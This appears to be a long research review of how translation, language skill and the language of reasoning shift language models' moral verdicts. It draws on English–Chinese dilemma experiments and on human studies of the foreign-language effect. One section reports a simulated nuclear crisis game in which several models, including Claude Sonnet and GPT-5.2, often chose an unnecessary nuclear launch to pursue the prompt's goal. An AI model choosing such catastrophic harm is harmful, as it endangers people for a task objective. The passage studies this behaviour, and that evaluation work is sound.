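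This experiment shows that a developer can deliberately change a model's moral lean, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic has done so. The origins of an open model's lean may also be unclear. Most developers of open models don't publish their training text, so researchers usually can't check whether it included the Moral Machine scenarios or thousands of pages about the trolley problem.

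## Can translation errors or weak language skill explain the differences?

Translation errors and weak language skill can partly explain the differences. A model may give a different verdict in Hindi than in English because the translation changed the question, or because the model misinterprets an accurate translation. Machine translation usually keeps the story of a dilemma intact, but translation checks often miss changes to words like "should". Weak language skill probably explains much of the lower accuracy of small and older models in languages such as Vietnamese. Either problem can make a model look more consequentialist or more deontological than it is.

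A bad translation would also mislead a fluent human reader, and it should affect every model that receives it. Weak language skill, by contrast, should affect weaker models most, and it should still cause errors when native speakers write the dilemmas themselves.

### When a translation changes the question

A translator might render the English question "Should you pull the lever?" in Spanish as "¿Debes tirar de la palanca?" The verb *debes* can mean "should", but it is stronger than *deberías* and often means "must". Thomson thought a passer-by may throw the switch, which doesn't imply that he must. A model whose answers fitted her view could therefore answer yes in English and no in Spanish without any change in its moral lean. "Sacrifice" is also awkward to translate, because *sacrificar* is the ordinary Spanish word for putting down a sick animal as well.

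This kind of wording has a large effect even within English. GPT-4o was much more likely to say that pulling the lever is permissible than to answer yes to "Should I pull the lever?"

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, reports a milder change in a real translation. He used Claude Sonnet to translate social-media posts from English into Polish. In one post, the writer asked whether he was wrong for "sleeping with her to break them up", and the Polish version used a much coarser verb. The facts are the same, but the coarser verb might make a reader judge the writer more harshly.

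The effect of a translation error also depends on where it occurs. Researchers usually repeat one instruction with every dilemma, so if the translation changes "should" to "must" in that instruction, all the answers in that language may shift in the same direction, which would look just like a cultural influence. Errors scattered across individual scenarios would mostly add noise.

### What human readers thought of the translations

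Jin and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate the MultiTP translations. Each person picked the language they knew best and rated 25 translated sentences or words from 1 (conveys none of the meaning) to 5 (conveys all of it). Of the 44 languages with ratings, 39 averaged at least 3, the score for conveying a substantial amount of the meaning. Russian averaged 4.78, Spanish 4.49, Hindi 3.94 and Arabic 3.58. Amharic, Polish, Albanian and Latin had the lowest averages, between 2.0 and 2.5.

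This evidence is thin. It consists of only 169 responses, and 11 languages, including Polish, had a single rater. The other 63 languages had none. Seven of the responses were for English, which was not supposed to be among the choices. English averaged 4.53, and if those raters were comparing the English text with itself, the half point below a perfect score is noise. A good average can also hide the error that matters most here, because a translation that turns "should" into "must" still conveys most of the sentence's meaning.

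Translation quality, at least as these raters judged it, is a poor explanation for one of the strangest results in MultiTP. Llama 3.1 70B always saved humans over pets in most languages, but not in a group of 24. If bad translations were the cause, the translations in those 24 languages should be worse. The eight that have ratings average 4.0, compared with 4.2 for the other rated languages. Dutch and Filipino are in the group despite ratings above 4.6, and the model saved the humans in Polish, Albanian, Latin and Finnish, which have four of the five lowest ratings.

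### What similarity scores can miss

Researchers can also check translations automatically. A program called an embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

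In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, to compare translations of the scenarios. They plotted ten scenarios from each of three groups: those that all the models got right in every language, those that all of them got wrong, and those that they got right only in the original language. Translations of the same scenario landed close together and far from other scenarios, so the researchers concluded that translation was unlikely to be the main cause of the differences.

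The plots show that a story about a personal trainer is still about a personal trainer in Arabic, but they are much weaker evidence that the moral question stayed the same. "You may pull the lever" and "you must pull the lever" make different moral claims, but they can score as very similar because they share a topic and most of their words. The check also covered only the scenarios, not the instructions, which contain words such as "reasonable" and "morally wrong".

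Jin and colleagues used back-translation, translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. This can miss errors that cancel out. If "should" is translated into Spanish as *debes*, which can also mean "must", it may well be translated back as "should".

Farid and colleagues ran one check on moral vocabulary. They translated an English dictionary of moral words with the same program they had used for the scenarios, then translated it back. Average similarity to the original was lowest for Arabic (0.68) and highest for Hindi (0.81). But their models did worst in Hindi on dilemmas from native speakers, the opposite of what one would expect if badly translated moral words were the problem.

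Skórski's study is larger, with 51,744 posts from Reddit and Twitter, but it covers only Polish. The average similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated pairs. He also trained classifiers to detect five moral foundations in the posts. Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a post expressing a foundation above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were nearly as high in Polish as in English, with gaps of 0.02 or less when he pooled the posts from each site.

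That is good evidence that translation preserves moral topics, but it doesn't show that translation preserves verdicts. "You must obey your father" and "you needn't obey your father" are both about authority. A classifier could label both correctly, so its accuracy wouldn't show whether a translator had turned one into the other. The labels also came from people who read the English posts, and nobody relabelled the Polish versions.

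Claude also graded a sample of its own translations and found errors such as bad grammar or reversed meaning in 1.5% of them. If translations of moral dilemmas were about as good, such errors would be far too rare to explain the roughly 20% of verdicts that differ between English and languages such as Russian and Chinese. But Farid and colleagues used an older and smaller translation program, so their error rate may well be higher.

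### Do the differences remain when native speakers write the dilemmas?

If translation were the main cause, the differences should shrink on dilemmas that didn't need translating. Farid and colleagues tested this with UniMoral, whose scenarios and human judgments they say were collected separately in each language. They scored each model's agreement with the human labels using weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. The 13 models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They concluded that translation can't be the main explanation for the advantage of English.

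The conclusion may be right, but this test is weaker evidence for it than the averages make it seem. If the dilemmas differ between languages, the English ones may be easier. Native speakers supplied the dilemmas, but Farid and colleagues wrote the instructions in all six languages, so the Hindi instructions could still be more or less forceful than the English ones.

It isn't clear how much the dilemmas differ. The researchers also report that the models' verdicts on UniMoral differed only 9% to 13% of the time between English, Spanish and Russian, a comparison that makes sense only if the dilemmas match. If they do, the models gave nearly the same answers in English and Russian, and the fall from 0.75 to 0.57 probably has more to do with the human labels than with how the models handle Russian.

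The averages also hide enormous differences between models:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

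Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well in all six languages. Llama 3.1 8B did best in Arabic, which Meta does not list as a supported language, and worst in Spanish, which it does. The largest Gemma 4 model did far worse in Arabic than the smallest. These results do not fit well with a general advantage for English.

Weak language skill doesn't explain Gemma 4 26B's UniMoral results either. The model scored 0.98 in Arabic and 0.93 in Hindi on the commonsense part of ETHICS, so it can clearly read both languages. Something about the UniMoral test must have gone wrong. The models had to reply in a strict computer-readable format, so a model that understood a dilemma could still fail by formatting its reply incorrectly. It could also fail by giving the same answer to every question, which would score 0.13 if that answer were right 29% of the time.

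The test with Chinese dilemmas has a different weakness, which is that the models scored close to chance. Each question had two possible answers, and the models averaged about 0.46 on the original Chinese questions from CMoralEval and slightly over 0.5 on the English and Russian translations. The original questions should have had an advantage, so the lower Chinese score seems to count against translation as the cause, but scores this close to guessing can't show much about how translation affects performance.

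### Could disagreement among people lower the scores?

A model can only match human labels as well as the labels reflect a real majority. Suppose that 60% of Hindi speakers think an action is acceptable, and that researchers take the majority view of three people chosen at random. The chance that these three reflect the wider majority is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

A model that always gave the most common view among Hindi speakers would therefore match the labels on such questions only 65% of the time. If 90% of English speakers agreed about their dilemmas, a model that gave their most common view would match the English labels 97% of the time. The model would score much lower in Hindi even if it read both languages perfectly.

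Disagreement of this kind can't explain the very low averages, though. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 in Hindi, and both it and Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.90 in Arabic, so the labels are consistent enough to allow high scores. Those high scores are unlikely to come from lucky default answers. If the Hindi score of 0.13 came from a model that always gave one answer, always giving the opposite answer would score about 0.59, which is below Llama's 0.79.

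The best score in each language ranges from 0.78 in Russian to 0.90 in English and Arabic, a much narrower spread than that of the averages. Differences in how much people agree might explain a gap of that size, but they can't explain a fall from 0.75 to 0.32.

### English and Vietnamese

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence of weak language skill. The researchers translated 2,170 moral scenarios so that each was in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and had bilingual annotators check the translations. The table gives the accuracy of five models, all now old, on single-sentence questions from ETHICS.

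| Model | English | Vietnamese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.5% | 86.7% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 77.1% | 15.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.8% | 73.4% | 17.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.5% | 67.3% | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.3% | 65.2% | 23.1 |

Every model received the same Vietnamese sentences. If translation errors had made the questions unanswerable, GPT-4 should have lost about as much as Llama 3 8B, but it lost less than half as much. The gap probably comes from differences in the models' Vietnamese skill. GPT-4 might also be better at inferring the intended meaning of a clumsy translation, so translation could still explain some of the gap.

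Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B further on correctly labelled questions in one language at a time. Training in English raised its accuracy in Vietnamese only from 65.2% to 65.5%, while training in Vietnamese raised it to 85.1%, close to GPT-4's score. The translations were unchanged, so they must have preserved most of the information the model had previously missed.

But the model may not have learned much Vietnamese. Training in Indonesian raised its Vietnamese accuracy to 81.4%, and training in Russian raised it to 80.3%, although neither language is related to Vietnamese. Perhaps the training mainly taught the model how to answer moral questions outside English. If so, the model originally did poorly partly because it failed to apply what it had learned in English, and not only because it failed to understand the words.

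Zhou and colleagues also claim that languages with less training text have an especially strong influence on the others, both good and bad, but their results are mixed. Training the model on wrong Vietnamese labels for the single-sentence questions lowered accuracy in the other four languages by an average of 2.0 points, while wrong English labels lowered it by 3.9. With paragraph-length questions, Vietnamese had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 7.4 points compared with 4.3 for English.

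All of these figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that any model became more consequentialist in Vietnamese. The longest scenarios come a little closer to testing this, because models had to apply a virtue-based, deontological or consequentialist principle. GPT-4's accuracy was 4.5 to 6.4 points lower in Vietnamese than in Russian for all three kinds of principle, so its difficulties in Vietnamese did not favour one theory by much.

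### How a misunderstanding can look like a moral lean

A model that misunderstands some questions may answer them at random, which pulls its results towards 50%. If p is the share of times it would choose an option when it understands, and m is the share of questions it misunderstands, then

observed share = (1 − m) × p + m × 0.5.

Llama 3.1 70B saved the larger group about 80% of the time in MultiTP. If it misunderstood 40% of the questions in some language and answered those at random, it would save the larger group only 68% of the time in that language (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and would look less consequentialist. With the same rate of misunderstanding, a model that never pushes the man off the footbridge when it understands the question would push him 20% of the time, and would look more consequentialist.

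Testing a model on two kinds of dilemma can help researchers tell a real moral shift from misunderstanding. A model that really became more consequentialist in Hindi should save the larger group more often and also push the man more often. If both results move towards 50% instead, misunderstanding is the more likely cause.

Refusals can produce a false lean in another way. Suppose a model answers yes to 30 of 100 footbridge questions in English and no to the other 70. In another language, it refuses half of those 30 and still answers no to the other 70. If researchers leave out the refusals, the share of yes answers falls from 30% to 18% (15 out of 85), and the model seems more deontological. This problem could be serious in a study like that of Vida and colleagues, who lost far more sessions in Arabic than in English.

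A default answer is harder to spot because it moves the results consistently in one direction. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't understand the question will look deontological on the footbridge dilemma. The effect also depends on how researchers code the answers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, "1" meant a clearly wrong act on the commonsense questions and a reasonable excuse on the deontology questions. A model that defaulted to "1" would look harsh on the commonsense questions and lenient on the deontology questions.

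Researchers could catch many of these problems by reversing the meaning of the answers and by adding questions with an obvious answer. Oh and Demberg's choice between killing people and killing nobody is one such question, and asking it in every language would take little effort. If a model did equally well on it in Hindi and English but still gave different verdicts on harder dilemmas, poor Hindi would be a much less convincing explanation.

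## Does the language a model reads matter more than the language it reasons in?

The reasoning language seems to matter more for how severe a model's verdicts are overall. In an experiment with English and Chinese, changing the reasoning language changed the share of harsh verdicts about twice as much as translating the dilemma did. But translating the dilemma changed at least as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. A simulated nuclear crisis in English and Japanese also suggests that the reasoning language matters more, though it tested only one model in one scenario. In both experiments, the instruction that set the reasoning language may have affected the answers in other ways.

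Most multilingual tests can't separate the effect of the language a model reads from the effect of the language it reasons in. A model given a dilemma in Chinese usually answers in Chinese and may also reason in Chinese, so if its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, either language effect could be the cause. Separating them requires tests in which the two languages differ, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning.

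### Four combinations of English and Chinese

In 2026, researchers tried this with two sets of everyday dilemmas. The first was 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a woman had taken in her sister and brother-in-law after they lost their home to their child's medical debts, and had asked them to stop showering together because it made her husband uncomfortable. The second was 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, which the researchers rewrote in the same first-person style. They used language models to translate each set into the other language.

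The models had to decide whether the writer had acted wrongly, and a "yes" counts here as a harsh verdict. Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of languages. The table gives the share of harsh verdicts on the Reddit posts for Baidu's Ernie 4.5, which changed the most, and Claude Sonnet 4, which changed very little.

| Dilemma | Reasoning | Ernie 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
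| English | English | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| English | Chinese | 33.7% | 40.0% |
| Chinese | English | 57.4% | 43.4% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 30.9% | 44.8% |

A standard test would include only the first and last rows, so it would show that Ernie became much more lenient in Chinese but not why.

Let H(d, r) be the share of harsh verdicts when the dilemma is in language d and the reasoning is in language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. Each effect is the average of two absolute differences:

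reasoning effect = ½ × (|H(E,C) − H(E,E)| + |H(C,C) − H(C,E)|)

input effect = ½ × (|H(C,E) − H(E,E)| + |H(C,C) − H(E,C)|)

For Ernie, the reasoning effect is about 24 percentage points (the mean of 21.2 and 26.5), and the input effect is under 3 points (the mean of 2.5 and 2.8). For Claude, the reasoning effect is about 2 points and the input effect is about 3.

The researchers report that, averaged across the nine models, the reasoning language had an effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit posts and the input language had an effect of 3.5. The results for the Chinese dilemmas were nearly the same, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Reasoning in Chinese usually made the verdicts more lenient.

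The exact ratio is uncertain because the shares published for each model do not reproduce these averages. Applying the formulas to those shares gives an effect on the Reddit posts of about 11 points for the reasoning language and 7 for the language the model reads. For the Chinese dilemmas, the effects are about 6 and 2 points. The reasoning language still has the larger effect in both sets, by a factor of about 1.5 for the Reddit posts and 3 for the Chinese dilemmas.

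### Why the flip rates give a different answer

The same experiment gives a different result when the measure is the flip rate. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language flipped an average of 17.8% of verdicts, while translating the dilemma flipped 18.3%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 13.1% and 16.1%. Across the nine models, the ratio of the reasoning-language flip rate to the translation flip rate ranged from 0.82 to 1.15 on the Reddit posts and from 0.56 to 1.08 on the Chinese dilemmas. The ratio would be about 2 if the reasoning language were twice as important for individual verdicts.

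Equal flip rates can go with very different net shifts. Imagine a model that gives 45 harsh verdicts on 100 dilemmas:

| Change | Harsh to lenient | Lenient to harsh | Flip rate | Harsh verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning language | 16 | 2 | 18% | 31 |
| Dilemma language | 10 | 8 | 18% | 43 |

Changing the language the model reads and changing the language it reasons in each flip 18 verdicts. Changing the reading language makes the model 14 points more lenient because nearly all the flips go the same way. Most of the flips from changing the reasoning language cancel out, so the model becomes only 2 points more lenient.

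The real flips were less lopsided than in this example, but they followed the same pattern. The researchers compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts in which the model and the text of the Reddit post stayed the same and only the reasoning language changed. Of the 2,518 flips, 1,710 went from harsh to lenient and 808 went the other way. The net shift was therefore (1,710 − 808) / 13,017, or about 7 percentage points towards leniency. Translating the dilemma made some models harsher and others more lenient.

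The language of the question therefore matters as much as the language of the reasoning for a model's verdict on a single problem, but the reasoning language matters more for whether the model is generally more forgiving in Chinese.

Language may also explain fewer of the flips than it appears to. The researchers ran each prompt once and did not reword the dilemmas within a single language, so nobody knows how many verdicts would have flipped if they had only paraphrased the English. Changing both languages at once flipped about 21% of verdicts on the Reddit posts, only slightly more than either change alone. This suggests that both changes affect many of the same borderline cases, although the figure would also be low if some verdicts flipped twice and ended up where they started. The net shift towards leniency is harder to attribute to random instability, which would not normally favour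 one direction.

At least one of the published figures for Grok 4 looks wrong. When it reasoned in Chinese about the English Reddit posts, its share of harsh verdicts rose from 34.4% to 53.6%. For that to happen, at least 19 of every 100 verdicts had to change, but the reported flip rate is 12.0%. The figures can all be correct only if the flip rate and the shares cover different sets of posts.

### Three models produce most of the difference

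Two of the models tested, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, had also done the original translations. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the Reddit test on eight of the nine models, using translations from Google Translate. The effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Input effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron | 0.8 | 7.7 |
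| Qwen | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GLM | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Grok | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The average effect of reasoning language was again more than twice that of input language, but this difference comes almost entirely from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. For the other five models, both effects average 3.3 points, so a typical model in this table was about equally sensitive to the language it read and the language it reasoned in.

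Translation errors are a smaller problem for the reasoning effect than for the input effect, because each reasoning comparison uses the same text of the dilemma. The input effect also includes whatever the translator changed. The original translations sometimes moved a story to a Chinese setting, for example by replacing YouTube clips with videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The input effect hardly changed when Google Translate was used instead, which is much less likely to make such changes, so they probably had little influence on the average.

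All four conditions used the same question, apart from the sentence that set the reasoning language, so a forceful translation of a word like "should" in the question can't explain the results. But someone who uses a model in Chinese would normally write the whole request in Chinese, so the experiment may underestimate how much the prompt language matters in ordinary use.

### Did the models reason in the language they were told to use?

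Models do not always reason in the language they are told to use. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that a model told to think in German may still think in its preferred language, usually English. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), models follow language instructions much more reliably in their final answers than in their reasoning. A model can therefore answer in the requested language after reasoning mostly in another.

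In the English–Chinese experiment, the models almost always reasoned in Chinese about English dilemmas when told to, but they were less reliable when told to reason in English about Chinese dilemmas. Claude always followed that instruction, and five other models followed it at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek followed it 74% of the time and Grok 73%. Ernie followed it 37% of the time on the Reddit posts and never on the dilemmas from CMoralEval.

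On those Chinese dilemmas, Ernie gave harsh verdicts 43.6% of the time when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If it never reasoned in English, the language of its reasoning cannot have caused this 12-point gap, and the instruction must have changed the verdicts in some other way.

The six models with high compliance give a better estimate. Averaged over both sets of dilemmas, their reasoning effect was 5.2 points and their input effect was 3.5, so the reasoning language had about one and a half times the effect of the input language. The three less compliant models had a much larger reasoning effect of 10.7 points and an input effect of 3.1. Their larger reasoning effect is weak evidence about reasoning language because these models were the worst at following the instruction.

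For a stricter test, researchers could write the opening of the reasoning in the chosen language and let the model continue it. Even that may not be enough, because *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, reports that models sometimes revert to another language partway through.

### What else did the instruction change?

The instruction told the model that it was a native English or Chinese speaker who thought exclusively in that language. This invites the model to play a role, and a model playing a Chinese speaker might apply what it treats as Chinese norms, even if it would answer differently when simply asked to write in Chinese.

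The post about the shower shows how this could happen. With the dilemma and reasoning in English, a model condemned the writer for restricting guests who were under great stress and had done no harm. With both in Chinese, it excused her because homeowners may set rules and because sharing a shower can be awkward in Chinese family culture. The post was an American-style Reddit post, so the appeal to Chinese culture looks more like what a Chinese speaker might be expected to say than a fact about the case. But the researchers chose this example because the verdict changed, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

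They tested the role-playing explanation on 30 stories and three models, using a new instruction to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. Compared with the original Chinese instruction, this reduced Ernie's flip rate from 50% to 37%, Qwen's from 29% to 25%, and Claude's from 12% to 8%. For Qwen and Claude, the reduction is about one story each. Most of the flips remained, so role-playing is probably not the whole explanation, but the sample is too small to show how much it contributes.

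The reasoning was also much shorter in Chinese, with about a quarter as many characters as in English. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, so the difference in content is less than fourfold. But lenient verdicts tended to follow shorter reasoning, and a model that writes less may raise fewer objections to what the writer did. Comparing English and Chinese reasoning with similar amounts of content would help separate the effect of length from that of language.

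Models may also reason better in some languages than in others. *x1* (2026) found that the choice of reasoning language affected models' results in mathematics and on cultural questions. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites evidence that making models reason in the language of the question lowers their accuracy on difficult problems but helps on questions about culture. However, poor Chinese probably doesn't explain Ernie's leniency, because Ernie comes from a Chinese developer and tended to reason in Chinese.

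The written reasoning doesn't fully account for the verdicts either. The researchers measured how similar a model's English and Chinese reasoning was for the same Reddit post. Overall, 19.3% of verdicts flipped, compared with 14.5% in the quarter of cases with the most similar reasoning. The rate fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, but this is partly circular because each explanation supports its verdict, so similar explanations usually accompany the same verdict.

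### A nuclear crisis in English and Japanese

Touchent tested the language the model reads separately from the language it reasons in, using the simulated nuclear crisis in which Claude Sonnet had launched far less often in Japanese. The crisis is a board game in which two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the last of ten rounds and chooses a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). The first nine rounds are the same each time a scenario is run. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win and Beta cannot retaliate.

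The two-by-two test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the scenario in which a launch is unnecessary because Alpha already controls 55% of the resource and Beta only 10%. Touchent told the model which language to use for its analysis and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often Claude launched.

| Prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
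| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

By the same formulas as before, the reasoning effect is ½ × (56 + 73), or about 65 points, and the input effect is ½ × (13 + 30), or about 22 points. A bad translation of the scenario can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both figures are for the same English scenario.

The prompt language probably mattered, though less than the reasoning language. Touchent has good support for attributing the effect to the reasoning language, but goes too far in ruling out the prompt language. When Claude reasoned in English, switching the prompt to Japanese produced a small drop in launches that was not statistically significant. When it reasoned in Japanese, the same switch cut launches from 11 in 30 runs to 2 in 30. If the prompt language made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about once in a hundred such experiments.

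The instruction itself had a large effect. In the main experiment, which did not mention a reasoning language, Claude launched 40% of the time when prompted in English. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised this to 93%, even though Claude was presumably doing so already. Touchent suggests that the demand for a full written analysis made the model more likely to treat the crisis as a problem of maximising gains.

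This makes the fall from 93% to 37% harder to interpret. The 37% rate, with an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, was almost the same as the 40% without any instruction. Reasoning in Japanese may have made Claude more restrained, or it may have prevented the instruction from making Claude more aggressive. Asking for a full analysis without naming a language would help distinguish these possibilities.

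It is also unclear how much Claude reasoned before deciding. The prompt asked for a public message, then the level of pressure, then the reasoning, so the reasoning Touchent could read came after the choice. Claude may have reasoned privately beforehand, but Touchent could not see in which language.

The order also matters for the moral language in Claude's replies. In the English version of this scenario in the main experiment, Claude launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used terms such as "civilians" or "moral cost", and in 11 of the 17 runs without them. Such terms appeared in 43% of its English replies and 80% of its Japanese ones, although the prompt contained none. They may reflect what led Claude not to launch, or they may only justify a decision it had already made.

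### How far does the nuclear result extend?

The two-by-two test covered only Claude Sonnet in one scenario. In the main experiment with nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese in at least one scenario. The other five models showed no such effect. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language, which left little room for language to increase the number of launches. That can't explain the lack of an effect in Gemini Flash 3, which launched 79% of the time in English and 85% in Japanese when a launch was unnecessary.

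French and Portuguese also made Claude Sonnet less likely to launch when a launch was unnecessary. It never launched in French, as in Japanese, and launched only 17% of the time in Portuguese. When the two sides were level, however, only Japanese had much effect, and Sonnet still launched at least 90% of the time in French and Portuguese. Unlike Sonnet, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched every time in French, even when a launch was unnecessary.

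The launch rates depend heavily on the game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, half of them about escalation in a crisis. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. The eight models included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which launched nearly every time in Touchent's game. One likely reason for the difference is that Touchent's prompt made launching a guaranteed win with no stated downside.

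Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. They did not compare languages, but this inconsistency is a good reason to repeat Touchent's test with many different crises before drawing conclusions about how models reason in Japanese.

### Is leniency or restraint a moral lean?

The English–Chinese experiment measured harshness, so it does not show whether models lean more towards consequentialism or deontology when they reason in Chinese. In the shower story, for example, a consequentialist could condemn the woman for making her guests' lives harder, and a deontologist could condemn her for intruding on the couple's privacy. The models' ranking of moral concerns also stayed much the same across the four conditions.

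Restraint in the nuclear game shows no more clearly which moral theory a model follows, since both theories would reject an unnecessary launch. Claude's launches in English are better evidence that it pursued the goal in the prompt than that it maximised welfare.

When Alpha would lose unless it launched, Japanese made little difference to Claude Sonnet, but it cut Claude Opus's launch rate from 90% to 43%. In one Japanese reply, Opus acknowledged that Alpha would lose without a launch but still refused, calling a one-sided nuclear attack a moral line. That sounds deontological, but the same reply mentioned the deaths of all Beta's civilians, which would be a consequentialist's main objection. Opus's rate also fell to 57% in both French and Portuguese, so its restraint was not unique to Japanese. Touchent did not run the two-by-two test on Opus, so it is unclear whether reading or reasoning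 in Japanese made the difference.

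## Do models show the foreign-language effect found in people?

There is no good evidence that models show the foreign-language effect. People are more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, but their answers to the switch case change little or not at all. The largest multilingual tests of language models use dilemmas closer to the switch case, so their results can't show whether models share the effect. It is also unclear which language, if any, should count as a model's native one.

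### Pushing the man in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. They randomly assigned each person to their native language or a foreign one learned later in life. Of those using their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those using a foreign language. The share was higher in the foreign language in all four groups, with gaps ranging from 7.5 percentage points among Koreans reading English to 65 in Israel, where there were only 18 participants.

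A second experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, added the switch case. The share who would push was 18% in the native language and 44% in the foreign one, while the share who would throw the switch barely differed, at 81% and 80%.

The switch case helps to rule out guessing, which would also pull a low share of pushing up towards 50%. If m is the share of people who guess, then

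0.18 × (1 − m) + 0.5 × m = 0.44, so m ≈ 0.81.

If 81% of people had guessed in the switch case too, only about 56% would have thrown the switch, far below the actual 80%.

The second experiment also counts against a cultural explanation. Native English speakers pushed more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), while native Spanish speakers pushed more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%). If Spanish simply brought more collectivist values to mind, both groups should have pushed more often in Spanish.

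*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found the same pattern in native speakers of Italian and Chinese. The table gives the share who approved of each action.

| Native language | Foreign language | Push: native, foreign | Switch: native, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | English or German | 12.8%, 40% | 53.8%, 67.7% |
| Chinese | English | 9.7%, 22.2% | 56.5%, 56.7% |

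Only the increases in pushing were statistically significant. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, so many people threw the switch in their native language that the rate could hardly rise. Here the rate could have risen much more, but it didn't change among the Chinese speakers. The 14-point rise among the Italian speakers could be chance, but with only about 100 participants, it could also be a real, smaller effect.

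### How large is the effect, and who shows it?

*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 19 papers, with 9,672 participants. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The average effect was 0.23 overall and 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, in which someone harms a person directly. On this scale, the rise from 20% to 33% that Costa and colleagues found is about 0.30.

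For impersonal dilemmas such as the switch, the average effect was 0.11. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as no effect, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.20, so a small effect is quite possible. The average for these dilemmas was 0.05 when people answered yes-or-no questions and 0.27 when they used rating scales.

Other estimates are lower. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis in which the effect was below the usual threshold for "small", even for personal dilemmas.

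Researchers also disagree about who shows the effect. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that people who knew the foreign language better made fewer utilitarian choices. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference, but the similarity of the two languages did. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish since early in life.

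Exposure to a language may matter too. *Modulatory role of foreign language experience on the Moral Foreign Language Effect* (Privitera, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Swedes showed the effect in French but not in English. The researchers who ran that study attributed the difference to the English-language films and music that Swedes grow up with.

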